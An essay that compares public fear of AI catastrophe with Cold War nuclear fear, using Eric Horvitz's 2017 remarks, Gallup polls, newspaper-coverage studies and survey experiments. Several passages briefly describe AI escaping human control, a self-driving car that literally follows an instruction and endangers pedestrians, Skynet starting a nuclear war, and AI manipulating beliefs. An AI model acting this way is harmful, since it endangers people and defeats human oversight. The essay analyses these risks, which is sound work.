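# AI Risk and the Nuclear Fears of the 1980s: What the Comparison Shows

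## What Horvitz said in 2017, and the claims it contains

Makers of both nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that their technology could end human civilisation. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb began warning of this in 1945, and the alarm spread to the public during the Cold War. Warnings about AI reached a mass audience only in the 2010s. Politicians, campaigners and researchers now often compare the two dangers. Some argue that AI deserves the attention nuclear weapons once received, and others that fear of AI has distracted people from a nuclear danger that never went away. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, expressed the second view to a journalist in 2017.

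### The arms race and the vocabulary of fear

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to 1991. In the arms race between them, each side built nuclear weapons to deter the other from attacking and responded to the other's new weapons by building more of its own. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. By the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 warheads, nearly all of them in those two countries, and many were on missiles that could reach their targets in about half an hour. Today nine states have roughly 12,000.

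An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would not meet this definition if the survivors could rebuild, and specialists disagree about whether a full nuclear exchange would. Much of the debate about existential risk from AI concerns loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended and the people responsible can no longer correct the systems or switch them off. Misuse is a separate danger, in which a user intends harm and the system does what the user wants.

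Public fear of a danger can be high by one common measure and low by another. Worry is how afraid people say they are when an interviewer asks about a named danger. Salience is how readily they name a danger without prompting, such as when a pollster asks for the most important problem facing the country. Someone may answer "very worried" to a question about nuclear war and otherwise go a year without thinking about it.

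A technology panic is public alarm about a technology that is out of proportion to the evidence of harm. Anyone who uses the term therefore has to measure the alarm, assess the evidence of harm, and show that the first is out of proportion to the second. A poll showing a high level of worry is not enough, because the worry may be justified.

### The interview in The Spinoff

The remark appeared in *Forget killer robots* (Junn, 2017), published on 13 November 2017 in The Spinoff, a New Zealand online magazine. The article contrasts Horvitz, then a director at Microsoft Research, with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In 2014 Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon, and in 2017 he had told a group of US governors that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street.

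Horvitz found such long-term questions interesting but said they were "getting way too much attention right now". He thought "people have somehow forgotten about nuclear weapons", which had been "a huge concern" in the 1980s. He said it was now "science fiction that dominates our minds" and called that "a huge distraction".

Junn travelled to Seattle at Microsoft's expense and disclosed this at the end of the article. Microsoft was building AI into products such as its voice assistant Cortana, so it had a commercial interest in keeping the public calm about AI. That is a reason to check what Horvitz said, but not evidence against him, and he had been saying much the same to other scientists since 2009. A more serious limitation is that these were spoken remarks, and Horvitz cites no poll or study for them in the published interview, although he had recently worked with Ethan Fast on a study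 of newspaper coverage of AI.

### Five claims

The remark, together with what Horvitz said around it, contains five separate claims:

1. Nuclear war was a large public concern in the 1980s.
2. People have since forgotten it.
3. Science fiction about AI has taken its place in their minds.
4. This preoccupation distracts from real harms.
5. People are far more likely than machines to destroy humanity.

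These claims can be true or false independently, and they call for different evidence. Polls from the 1980s can settle whether nuclear war was a large concern. It is harder to say whether people have "forgotten" it, because the word describes how often people think about nuclear war much better than how much they worry about it. People who rarely mention nuclear war may still be frightened of it when asked. The interview's timing is also a little awkward for Horvitz, since it appeared ten weeks after North Korea's sixth nuclear test.

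The claim that AI fiction took the place of nuclear fear could mean only that one concern fell while the other rose, which a count of news stories or poll answers could show. It could also mean displacement, where attention to one danger reduces attention to another. A fall in one and a rise in the other cannot establish displacement, because nuclear fear may have faded for other reasons, such as the end of the Cold War. Horvitz's "all of a sudden" suggests only the timing, but his word "distraction" commits him to displacement of some kind.

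Horvitz thought people were being distracted partly from other harms, above all propaganda, and partly from benefits. Films about the Terminator, he said, "sell many more tickets than movies about saving people from cholera epidemics". He was referring to AI forecasts of outbreaks, which, according to the article, might save up to 100,000 lives a year. Neglect could have many causes, so to support the charge of distraction one would have to show that people neglect these harms and benefits *because* they are thinking about killer robots.

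Horvitz saw "a much higher probability that humanity could wipe out humanity" than that machines would. This comparison leaves open how large either probability is, so a person could accept it and still think the risk from machines is far too high. If a government or a terrorist group killed everyone with a weapon designed using AI, that would count as humanity destroying itself under Horvitz's wording. A rise in the danger from AI could therefore make his claim more true.

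The one argument he gave for the comparison is weak, though he may still have been right about the odds. He saw "no reason why powerful intelligences would be malevolent", but the usual case for loss of control does not need malevolence. Horvitz knew this, because he had helped to explain it two years before. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) imagined a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and a car that then drives at 125 miles an hour with no regard for pedestrians. They named this kind of failure after the Sorcerer's Apprentice and wrote that many of the stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on it. The car does harm without malice, by following a badly given instruction too literally, and a more capable system could do the same with worse results.

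### What he feared instead

Horvitz told Junn that he worried about what people would do with AI. One of his deepest concerns was that it could take marketing and propaganda "to new levels". He pointed out that armies already ran psychological operations by hand, but a machine could learn the gaps and biases in human thinking and use them to change what someone believes. He said AI systems were already spreading manipulative material on Facebook and Twitter. He also expected that within a few years software would produce realistic video of a political figure saying anything the video's maker wanted, and he doubted that malevolent governments would "sit on their hands".

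On persuasion, later research has given him some support: in experiments, conversations with AI systems have shifted what people believe.

This fear is compatible with considerable concern about AI. Horvitz and Musk agreed that the technology could do serious harm, but they disagreed about how that might happen and differed widely on how likely machines were to act against everyone's wishes.

### His record from 2009 to 2015

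Horvitz already held most of his 2017 position by 2009. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, he convened a panel on the field's long-term future, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panelists to examine the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI's future. They worked in three groups, on long-term outcomes, shorter-term problems, and law and ethics. In February 2009 they met at Asilomar in California, which had symbolic value because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

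The panel had already made the complaint about distraction in 2009, without the nuclear comparison. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about the "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems" and about an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of computers designs a more intelligent one. The group on long-term outcomes observed that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked more ordinary problems. It suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

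But the panellists also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely one was. The group on shorter-term problems discussed how criminals or hostile governments could use AI to learn about individuals over a long period and then secretly act against them. Horvitz's fear of machine-made manipulation in 2017 is similar.

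The panel's scepticism is only moderate evidence about the danger itself. Horvitz and Selman give the view of leading researchers, but their interim report contains no probability and does not explain why the scientists were comfortable. The field was also moving slowly at the time, and they mention that AI scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from some years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had felt the warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. He wrote that five years on, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

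Horvitz responded to the growing interest by building institutions. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the project of that name, which runs recurring expert reviews from Stanford, to the AAAI panel. Several statements from 2015 show that he still thought the danger was low.

In January 2015 he joined Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and hundreds of others in signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks. The letter called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which people with almost any view about catastrophe could support. Some headlines presented it as a cry of alarm, but Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* more accurately described it as "a pretty bloodless affair".

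Horvitz was blunter in a video about a prize he had won, which the BBC reported in *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. He said of the prospect of losing control of certain kinds of intelligence, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." His reason was that he expected developers to be "very proactive" in how they put AI systems to use. His optimism therefore depended on his expectation that people would take precautions, so it doesn't support the view that precautions are unnecessary.

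The same month he wrote a guest post with Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of AAAI, titled *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015). They noted that several luminaries had spoken publicly about a threat to humanity's future, and that new technologies naturally generate new anxieties. They also wrote, in a sentence that circulated widely, that "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact." In the next sentence, which began with "However", they said that a great deal of work remained to address the risks of relying on AI.

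Members of LessWrong, the forum where that thread ran, disagreed about how to read the post. One of them, in *misleading title removed*, thought the two men were playing down superintelligence and stressing the risks of less capable systems. Another called this a misreading and pointed out that both men were near the top of a list of signatories, apparently that of the open letter. Both readers were partly right, as a longer version of the article showed in October.

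That version drops the sentence about science fiction. Dietterich and Horvitz now wrote that computer scientists must continue to investigate loss of control "via any pathway", even though they judged the risks "to be very small and far in the future". They also doubted an intelligence explosion because it runs counter to what researchers understand about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Some problems need so much computation that even a cleverer program cannot solve them quickly. They conceded that nobody had explored the possibility of such an explosion in depth with formal work, and that systems which redesign themselves might still make significant jumps in ability. They added that a system would not need to be very intelligent to be dangerous if somebody gave it control of large weapons systems or of machines that synthesise biological molecules.

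They wanted most of the effort to go elsewhere, to five nearer risks:

- programming errors in AI software;
- cyberattacks on AI systems;
- instructions that a system follows too literally;
- confused handovers of control between people and machines, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot;
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

In *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, Microsoft's own account of the article, Linn added "Fear" as another risk to consider. The authors had asked only that computer scientists keep an open, two-way channel with the public.

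### The 2023 statement and after

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of business leaders and academics had signed it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Horvitz among the AI scientists who signed, as chief scientific officer of Microsoft, but does not include signing dates.

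In the same year, he was one of about two dozen people, including Markus Anderljung, who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper argued for safety standards and government oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time.

Horvitz's public position on how much attention the risk of extinction from AI deserves has changed since 2017. He told Junn then that questions about AI and human survival were getting far too much attention, and he described nuclear weapons as the forgotten danger. He later signed a one-sentence statement that asks governments and the public to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority of the same order as nuclear war.

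The signature does not show whether Horvitz also thinks the danger is more probable. The statement gives no probability, and it does not distinguish between machines that escape control and people who misuse them. Someone who still believed every word about humanity wiping out humanity could have signed it sincerely. A small chance of extinction can also justify a large effort, and in 2015 Horvitz already wanted researchers to study a risk he called very small.

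His own later writing emphasizes misuse and social harm. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) lists risks to information and media integrity, biosecurity, fairness, safety and reliability, and privacy and security, then discusses slower effects on jobs, culture and human agency. He does not mention extinction, or loss of control under that name. He also leaves out the 2023 signature and the remark about nuclear weapons, so the essay does not explain the change. He does admit that "We have a poor understanding of the capabilities of AI systems," which would have been out of place in 2009, when the panel wrote of scientists' comfort. He recalls that after seeing an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in August 2022, he sought permission to show it to experts in other disciplines.

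By 2026 this gap in understanding had become his main public warning. In an editorial in *Science*, Horvitz and the computer scientist Robert West argued that the period in which people can still make sense of AI may be ending. Udinmwen (2026), in *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap*, summarized their concern that AI will understand people far better than people understand AI. Pettersen (2026), in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, quotes their central fear, dependence on systems "that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". Horvitz and West also expect such systems to learn the fears and the need for belonging behind people's preferences, which extends the worry about manipulation that Horvitz voiced in 2017. The phrase about guidance goes further than anything in that interview. It describes human control weakening even without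 a malevolent machine or user, though this is far from a prediction of extinction.

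## What surveys and news counts show about attention to nuclear war and AI

Horvitz's first three claims about public attention are that nuclear fear was large, that it faded, and that AI took its place. Since 1944, pollsters have asked Americans about the prospect of another world war, so we have plenty of data to check the first two claims. But measures of worry and salience often give conflicting results.

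### A fear that few people volunteered

Late in 1981, TIME reported that 63% of the Americans in its poll saw a real chance of nuclear war breaking out somewhere in the world within five years. In October 1982, Gallup asked an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Only 3% named war, nuclear war or international tensions, while 61% named unemployment.

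Gallup repeated the question regularly, and *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*, in the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics, collects the answers. Respondents could name more than one problem. A dash means there is no separate figure.

| Gallup survey | War, nuclear war, international tensions | Other international problems | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1982 | 3% | 2% | 61% |
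| April 1983 | 11% | 2% | 54% |
| October 1983 | 14% | 7% | 41% |
| February 1984 | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| January 1985 | 27% | – | 20% |
| July 1986 | 22% | – | 23% |
| April 1987 | 23% | – | 13% |
| September 1988 | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| November 1989 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

In January 1985 and again in April 1987, more respondents named war and international tension than any other problem. War also ranked first in a June 1985 Gallup poll of 1,528 adults, in which 23% cited fear of war and international unrest and 21% cited unemployment (Los Angeles Times, 1985). On this evidence, Horvitz was right that the concern was large, at least in the mid-1980s.

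The war category covers more than nuclear war. In January 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), 30% of Americans named international tensions, but only 11% named the threat of nuclear war and the arms race. Others were thinking of terrorism or the Middle East. The jump in January 1985 may also partly reflect a change in how answers were grouped, because the separate row for other international problems disappears in that survey and returns in 1988. If Gallup had counted those answers in the war category in February 1984, that month's figure could have been as high as 22%.

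Some accounts give a higher figure, with 24% naming nuclear war in December 1983, up from a far lower share in July. The Sourcebook has no survey from either month. Its figures closest to December are 14% in October 1983 and 11% in February 1984, so if the share did reach 24%, it had fallen to 11% by February. A short spike is possible, since about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack, on 20 November.

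Surveys from the period show that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982 and was declining by the autumn of 1983, according to *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell 2023), a master's thesis on media and nuclear fear. So people mentioned nuclear war unprompted least often when they most expected it, and more often once that expectation had begun to fade.

Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986), in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, examined this gap between what people feared and what they named. People name only a few problems in answer to an open question, and the words "facing this country today" favour problems they are already living with. A worker who had just lost his job in 1982 could have been terrified of nuclear war and still have said "unemployment". The table fits this explanation, because answers about war rose as answers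 about unemployment fell from 61% to 20%. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* (1985) described a similar shift in a January poll of 1,017 adults, in which concern about nuclear war grew while concern about jobs and the economy waned.

Powell describes a study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman of American high-school seniors surveyed between 1975 and 1984. They separated "nuclear concern", which meant worrying often about the risk of war, from "nuclear despair", which meant believing that annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not come through. The two were uncorrelated. Concerned students were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while despairing students were less so. A poll that finds a high level of fear is therefore weak evidence of whether people will act on it.

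### How the concern faded, and what stayed

The share of survey respondents who named war or international tensions fell from 23% in April 1987 to 5% in September 1988, or to 9% with other international problems included. Between those surveys, in December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. The share was 1% in a survey Gallup began on 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall opened, and below half a percent by August 1994.

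Much of the concern shifted to drug abuse, which 38% of Americans named in that November 1989 survey, up from 11% in April 1987. It then shifted to the economy in the early 1990s, and later to crime. AI is not among the problems listed for any year up to 1997, although the list leaves out some that few people mentioned.

People still worried about nuclear weapons after the Cold War when asked about them directly. Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke (1994), in *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment*, surveyed 1,301 members of the public, along with members of the Union of Concerned Scientists and technical staff at four national laboratories. A majority of each group thought the end of the Cold War had made nuclear war, proliferation and nuclear terrorism more likely. But hardly anyone named war as the country's most important problem in the same year.

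The public had turned away from nuclear danger before. *From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer, describes cycles of activism and apparent passivity, with a long quiet period from 1963 to the late 1970s. Newspapers of the time hardly mentioned AI, so it cannot have caused that lapse, and nuclear fear can evidently fade without a competing technology.

By the time Horvitz spoke to Junn, the public had paid little attention to nuclear war for nearly three decades. The FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016), written for disarmament campaigners, found that nuclear weapons ranked "exceptionally low" on the public's list of concerns. If "forgotten" means that people seldom raised the subject themselves, Horvitz had good evidence.

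Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 quickly revived worry about nuclear war. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a survey in which the share of respondents concerned about a Russian nuclear attack on the United States rose from 60% to 71% in a year, and concern about the use of a nuclear weapon in Ukraine reached 77%. In March 2022, 69% of Americans told the polling company YouGov they were concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war, and in autumn 2025 the figure was still 65%. In the later poll, 46% thought a nuclear war was likely within ten years.

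Other measures have fallen further. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, surveyed 1,133 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49% thought the war in Ukraine had increased the chance of someone using nuclear weapons. In March 2022, 71% had thought so, though the question was worded slightly differently. People may not have felt safer overall, because the question concerned only one war. In the 2026 poll, 59% had little or no trust in Donald Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons.

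### Did attention follow the danger?

The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, when nuclear war was near the top of Gallup's list. The stockpile and public attention have both fallen a long way since, but they often did not move together. The Soviet arsenal grew several times over during Boyer's quiet years. By late 1989 attention had fallen to almost nothing, while the two superpowers still had tens of thousands of warheads.

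The number of warheads affects how bad a war could be, but the chance of war depends on what governments intend, how they handle a crisis and whether their warning systems work. A fall from 70,000 warheads to 12,000 therefore does not make war six times less likely. The collapse in attention after 1987 was partly reasonable, because relations between Washington and Moscow improved much faster than either side could dismantle its weapons.

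Public expectations of war do seem to have responded to those relations. In *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, Mueller analysed answers to some 200 poll questions, asked from 1944 onwards, about whether people expected another world war. His regression analysis found that expectations rose and fell with measures of Cold War activity. Recent surveys show the same sensitivity. In 2026, the polling company Ipsos recorded a five-point rise in fear of a third world war, in a survey that began shortly after Trump had threatened to end an entire civilisation. Fear of total economic collapse rose by the same amount.

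Slow and technical changes attract less notice, even when they matter. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty, which allowed no second extension, expired on 5 February 2026. In an AP-NORC poll conducted two weeks later, the share of Americans who thought the war in Ukraine had raised the nuclear risk was 22 points lower than in 2022. The treaty's expiry removed a legal limit and the basis for inspections and data exchanges, but no event comparable to an invasion drew public attention to it.

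### When the science fiction was about nuclear war

The best-known AI films of the 1980s were about nuclear war, although Horvitz contrasted the real danger of nuclear weapons with the imaginary one of science fiction. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into the military computer that controls the American missiles and starts what he thinks is a game. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet turns against people and starts a nuclear war to destroy them. Nuclear weapons do most of the killing in that story, which Horvitz cited when he complained to Junn about the ticket sales of Terminator films.

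Computer scientists had a version of this worry in which the machines were unreliable rather than hostile. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative to build military AI, including an autonomous vehicle and a system for managing naval battles. The same year, Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against ballistic missiles that would have needed computers to track and intercept thousands of objects within minutes. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of discussions among researchers in California, opposed relying on computers for such decisions. Three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, argued that a nuclear crisis would produce many situations that AI's designers had not foreseen, and that AI would be unreliable in them.

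David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from an advisory panel on the missile shield in 1985. He argued that nobody could trust the software because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before it had to work in a war. He also doubted that AI techniques would help. These critics paid attention to computers as part of their concern about nuclear war, because they feared that people trusted computers too much and that this could lead to one.

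*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) found that "space weapons" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI in the New York Times between 1986 and 1989. A 1986 article suggested that a new kind of computing might lead to AI and perhaps to the control of Reagan's missile shield. The newspaper associated AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, more than twenty years before Horvitz complained about that association.

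### Thirty years of AI in the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz wanted to know how a general audience had thought about AI over several decades, but no opinion poll went back far enough, so they collected the full text of more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. They then extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which gave them just over 8,000.

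They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the paragraphs. Three workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its attitude to AI's future, which they scored on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. They also marked whether it expressed any hopes or concerns from a list, such as better healthcare, job losses or loss of control. Fast and Horvitz grouped the relevant paragraphs by article and year, then divided by the number of articles the newspaper had published, so that growth in the newspaper would not be mistaken for growing interest in AI.

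Coverage fell after 1987, when commercial enthusiasm for AI collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz could not explain the rise, but noted that neural networks had begun to succeed at language and perception, and that the newspaper had run a front-page story on the meeting Horvitz had organised at Asilomar.

This timing fits poorly with the claim that AI replaced nuclear war. Attention to nuclear war collapsed in 1987 and 1988, about twenty years before AI coverage started to climb. When Gallup's war category fell below half a percent in 1994 and early 1995, New York Times interest in AI was near its lowest level, so AI cannot have pushed nuclear war out of people's minds then. AI might have made it harder for nuclear fear to return in the 2010s, but that is a much weaker claim than Horvitz's.

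The tone of the coverage does not fit his complaint very well either. Optimistic New York Times articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one across the thirty years, and both kinds increased after 2009. The share of AI articles mentioning fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from the 1980s, but from a very low level. The workers found only 231 mentions of this fear in the entire period, fewer than eight a year on average.

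The increase also calls for caution. Because some concerns were rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if even one of the three workers had marked it. When they tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express that concern. Requiring two workers to mark a paragraph would have removed those errors but missed about 40% of the real cases. Loss of control was mentioned so rarely that mistakes of this size could considerably change the figure for a single year.

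To look for the same trend on Reddit, they trained a program on the labelled newspaper paragraphs and ran it on posts that mentioned AI. The Reddit trend matched the newspaper trend. The posts date only from 2010 to 2015, so they are evidence for the recent rise but not for the comparison with the 1980s.

The category also mixes fiction with professional opinion. Fast and Horvitz gave their workers Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples of loss of control. But a 2009 article they quote to show the growing fear describes computer scientists debating whether to limit AI research, which was the subject of Horvitz's own panel. A rise in this count could reflect more talk about films, more warnings from scientists, or both. The study has no comparable count for nuclear war, so it cannot show that attention shifted from one subject to the other.

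### Asking about both dangers at once

The fairest test of the third claim is a survey with equivalent questions about nuclear war and AI. Few such surveys exist, and pollsters repeat even fewer. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare.

Until recently, people named nuclear war far more often than AI as a possible cause of human extinction. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) asked people in the United Kingdom what might cause extinction, without offering a list. Climate change came up in 58% of answers, nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, and AI in 9%. The survey came seven years after Horvitz said that AI dominated people's minds and more than a year after the one-sentence statement he signed.

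In a 2023 YouGov poll in the United States, 66% of respondents were concerned that nuclear weapons could end humanity, and AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes. Concern about nuclear weapons did not vary with age, but 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll of 1,128 adults, respondents chose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Of these respondents, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

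Chapman University in California runs a yearly survey that asks people how afraid they are of a long list of things and reports the share who are afraid or very afraid. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024), 55.8% feared Russia using nuclear weapons, 55.0% feared North Korea doing so, and 46.8% feared AI replacing people at work. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), the nuclear fears had fallen to 53.7% for Russia and 49.8% for North Korea, while fear of AI replacing people at work had risen to 49.2%.

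This may offer some support for displacement, but other fears changed too. Fear of a terrorist attack and of not having enough money each fell by about three points, and fear of corrupt officials rose by about four. It would be odd to attribute the decline in nuclear fear to AI without considering these other changes.

The 2026 survey questioned 1,221 American adults online between 7 and 21 April. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third, at 51.9%, and fear of AI harming the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report on the results. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that both fears outranked climate change and cyberterrorism.

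Fear of the United States joining another world war was even higher, at 58%, and had risen from sixth place to second since 2025. Christopher Bader, one of the survey's leaders, linked the rise to the conflict with Iran. Fear of AI and fear of a world war were both near the top of the list in the same month, which makes it unlikely that one simply replaced the other.

AI's sudden appearance in the top ten is weak evidence that fear of AI has grown, because the survey's questions changed. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* described 2026 as the first year in which Chapman's researchers had asked about AI, but they had already asked about AI and jobs. The new questions covered politics and the economy, so respondents could not have reported those fears in earlier surveys. The article also notes a margin of error of 3.79 percentage points, which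 makes the order from third to tenth place very uncertain.

YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026) reports a poll of 1,559 adults from 25 to 27 July. In it, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, while 85% were concerned about North Korea having nuclear weapons and 82% about Iran. The questions differ too much to rank the two fears, but the answers suggest that many Americans still worry about nuclear weapons.

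### High worry and low priority in 2026

Polls that ask only about AI have found a great deal of fear. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. Horvitz ranked the two dangers in roughly the same order in 2017, which suggests that the public is less preoccupied with rebellious machines than he supposed.

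The research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico, between 13 and 15 September, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers. The poll took place days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development, and while warnings from the company's staff were in the news, so some of the alarm may prove temporary.

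Far fewer people treat AI as a political priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not choose AI as one of their two issues.

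Public attitudes to AI resemble attitudes to nuclear war in 1982, when many people expected a war but hardly anyone named it as a top concern. It would be too harsh to conclude in either case that people don't care. Voters may care a good deal and still put the cost of living first, or see nothing a politician could do about AI.

The answer also depends on how many choices people have and how far ahead they are looking. GZERO Media (2026) reported another Public First survey, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and geopolitical rivalry. A question about the next five years invites people to name dangers that have not yet arrived, which Gallup's question about "today" discouraged.

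### Fear, evidence and cause

Even the highest of these figures cannot show that a fear is excessive. If the chance of nuclear war in 1985 was one in a hundred, the 27% of Americans who named war or international tension that January could have been alarmists or the only people taking a terrible risk seriously, and we could not tell which from Gallup's figures. Low figures are just as ambiguous. The FrameWorks researchers believed that the nuclear threat was growing, so they treated public indifference as a problem to solve, but someone who thought deterrence was working could have called the same indifference good sense.

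The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. A person may say she is concerned because she thinks extinction is likely, or because she thinks it very unlikely but too awful to ignore. YouGov also found in 2023 that mentioning a possible cause of extinction made people more likely to say they were concerned about it. Surveys that list dangers can therefore raise the worry they are meant to measure, and a danger left off the list will appear to worry no one.

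The trends also don't show whether rising interest in AI affected attention to nuclear weapons in the 2010s, when few people talked about them. AI may have taken up attention that would otherwise have gone to the bomb. Nuclear war might instead have stayed out of mind until Russia invaded Ukraine, whatever happened in computing, or films and warnings about AI may have reminded some people of it. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to draw one group's attention to one of the dangers, give a second group no such prompt, and compare how both groups then felt about the other danger.

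## Experiments on whether one fear displaces another

Others, both before and after Horvitz, called fear of an AI catastrophe a distraction. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* that misguided fears about AI could divert resources, and the complaint became common in 2023, when warnings of extinction reached the front pages. Most critics meant that this fear drew attention away from biased or harmful AI systems already in use. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers went further in the magazine *Noema*, arguing that making extinction from AI a priority would probably distract people from dangers outside AI, including nuclear war. They reasoned that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it.

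An experiment can test whether one fear causes another to fade by randomly assigning some people to read about a danger and others to read nothing. If displacement occurs, the readers will care less about a second danger than the people who read nothing. They might instead care more, because worry can spread from one subject to another. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls this the affect-generalization hypothesis.

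### Two fears about AI

The best test so far compares two worries about AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

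Hoes and Gilardi had each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that only the topic would differ between the treatment groups.

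Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up probability and severity, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses, and a dash means the article gives no figure.

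| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

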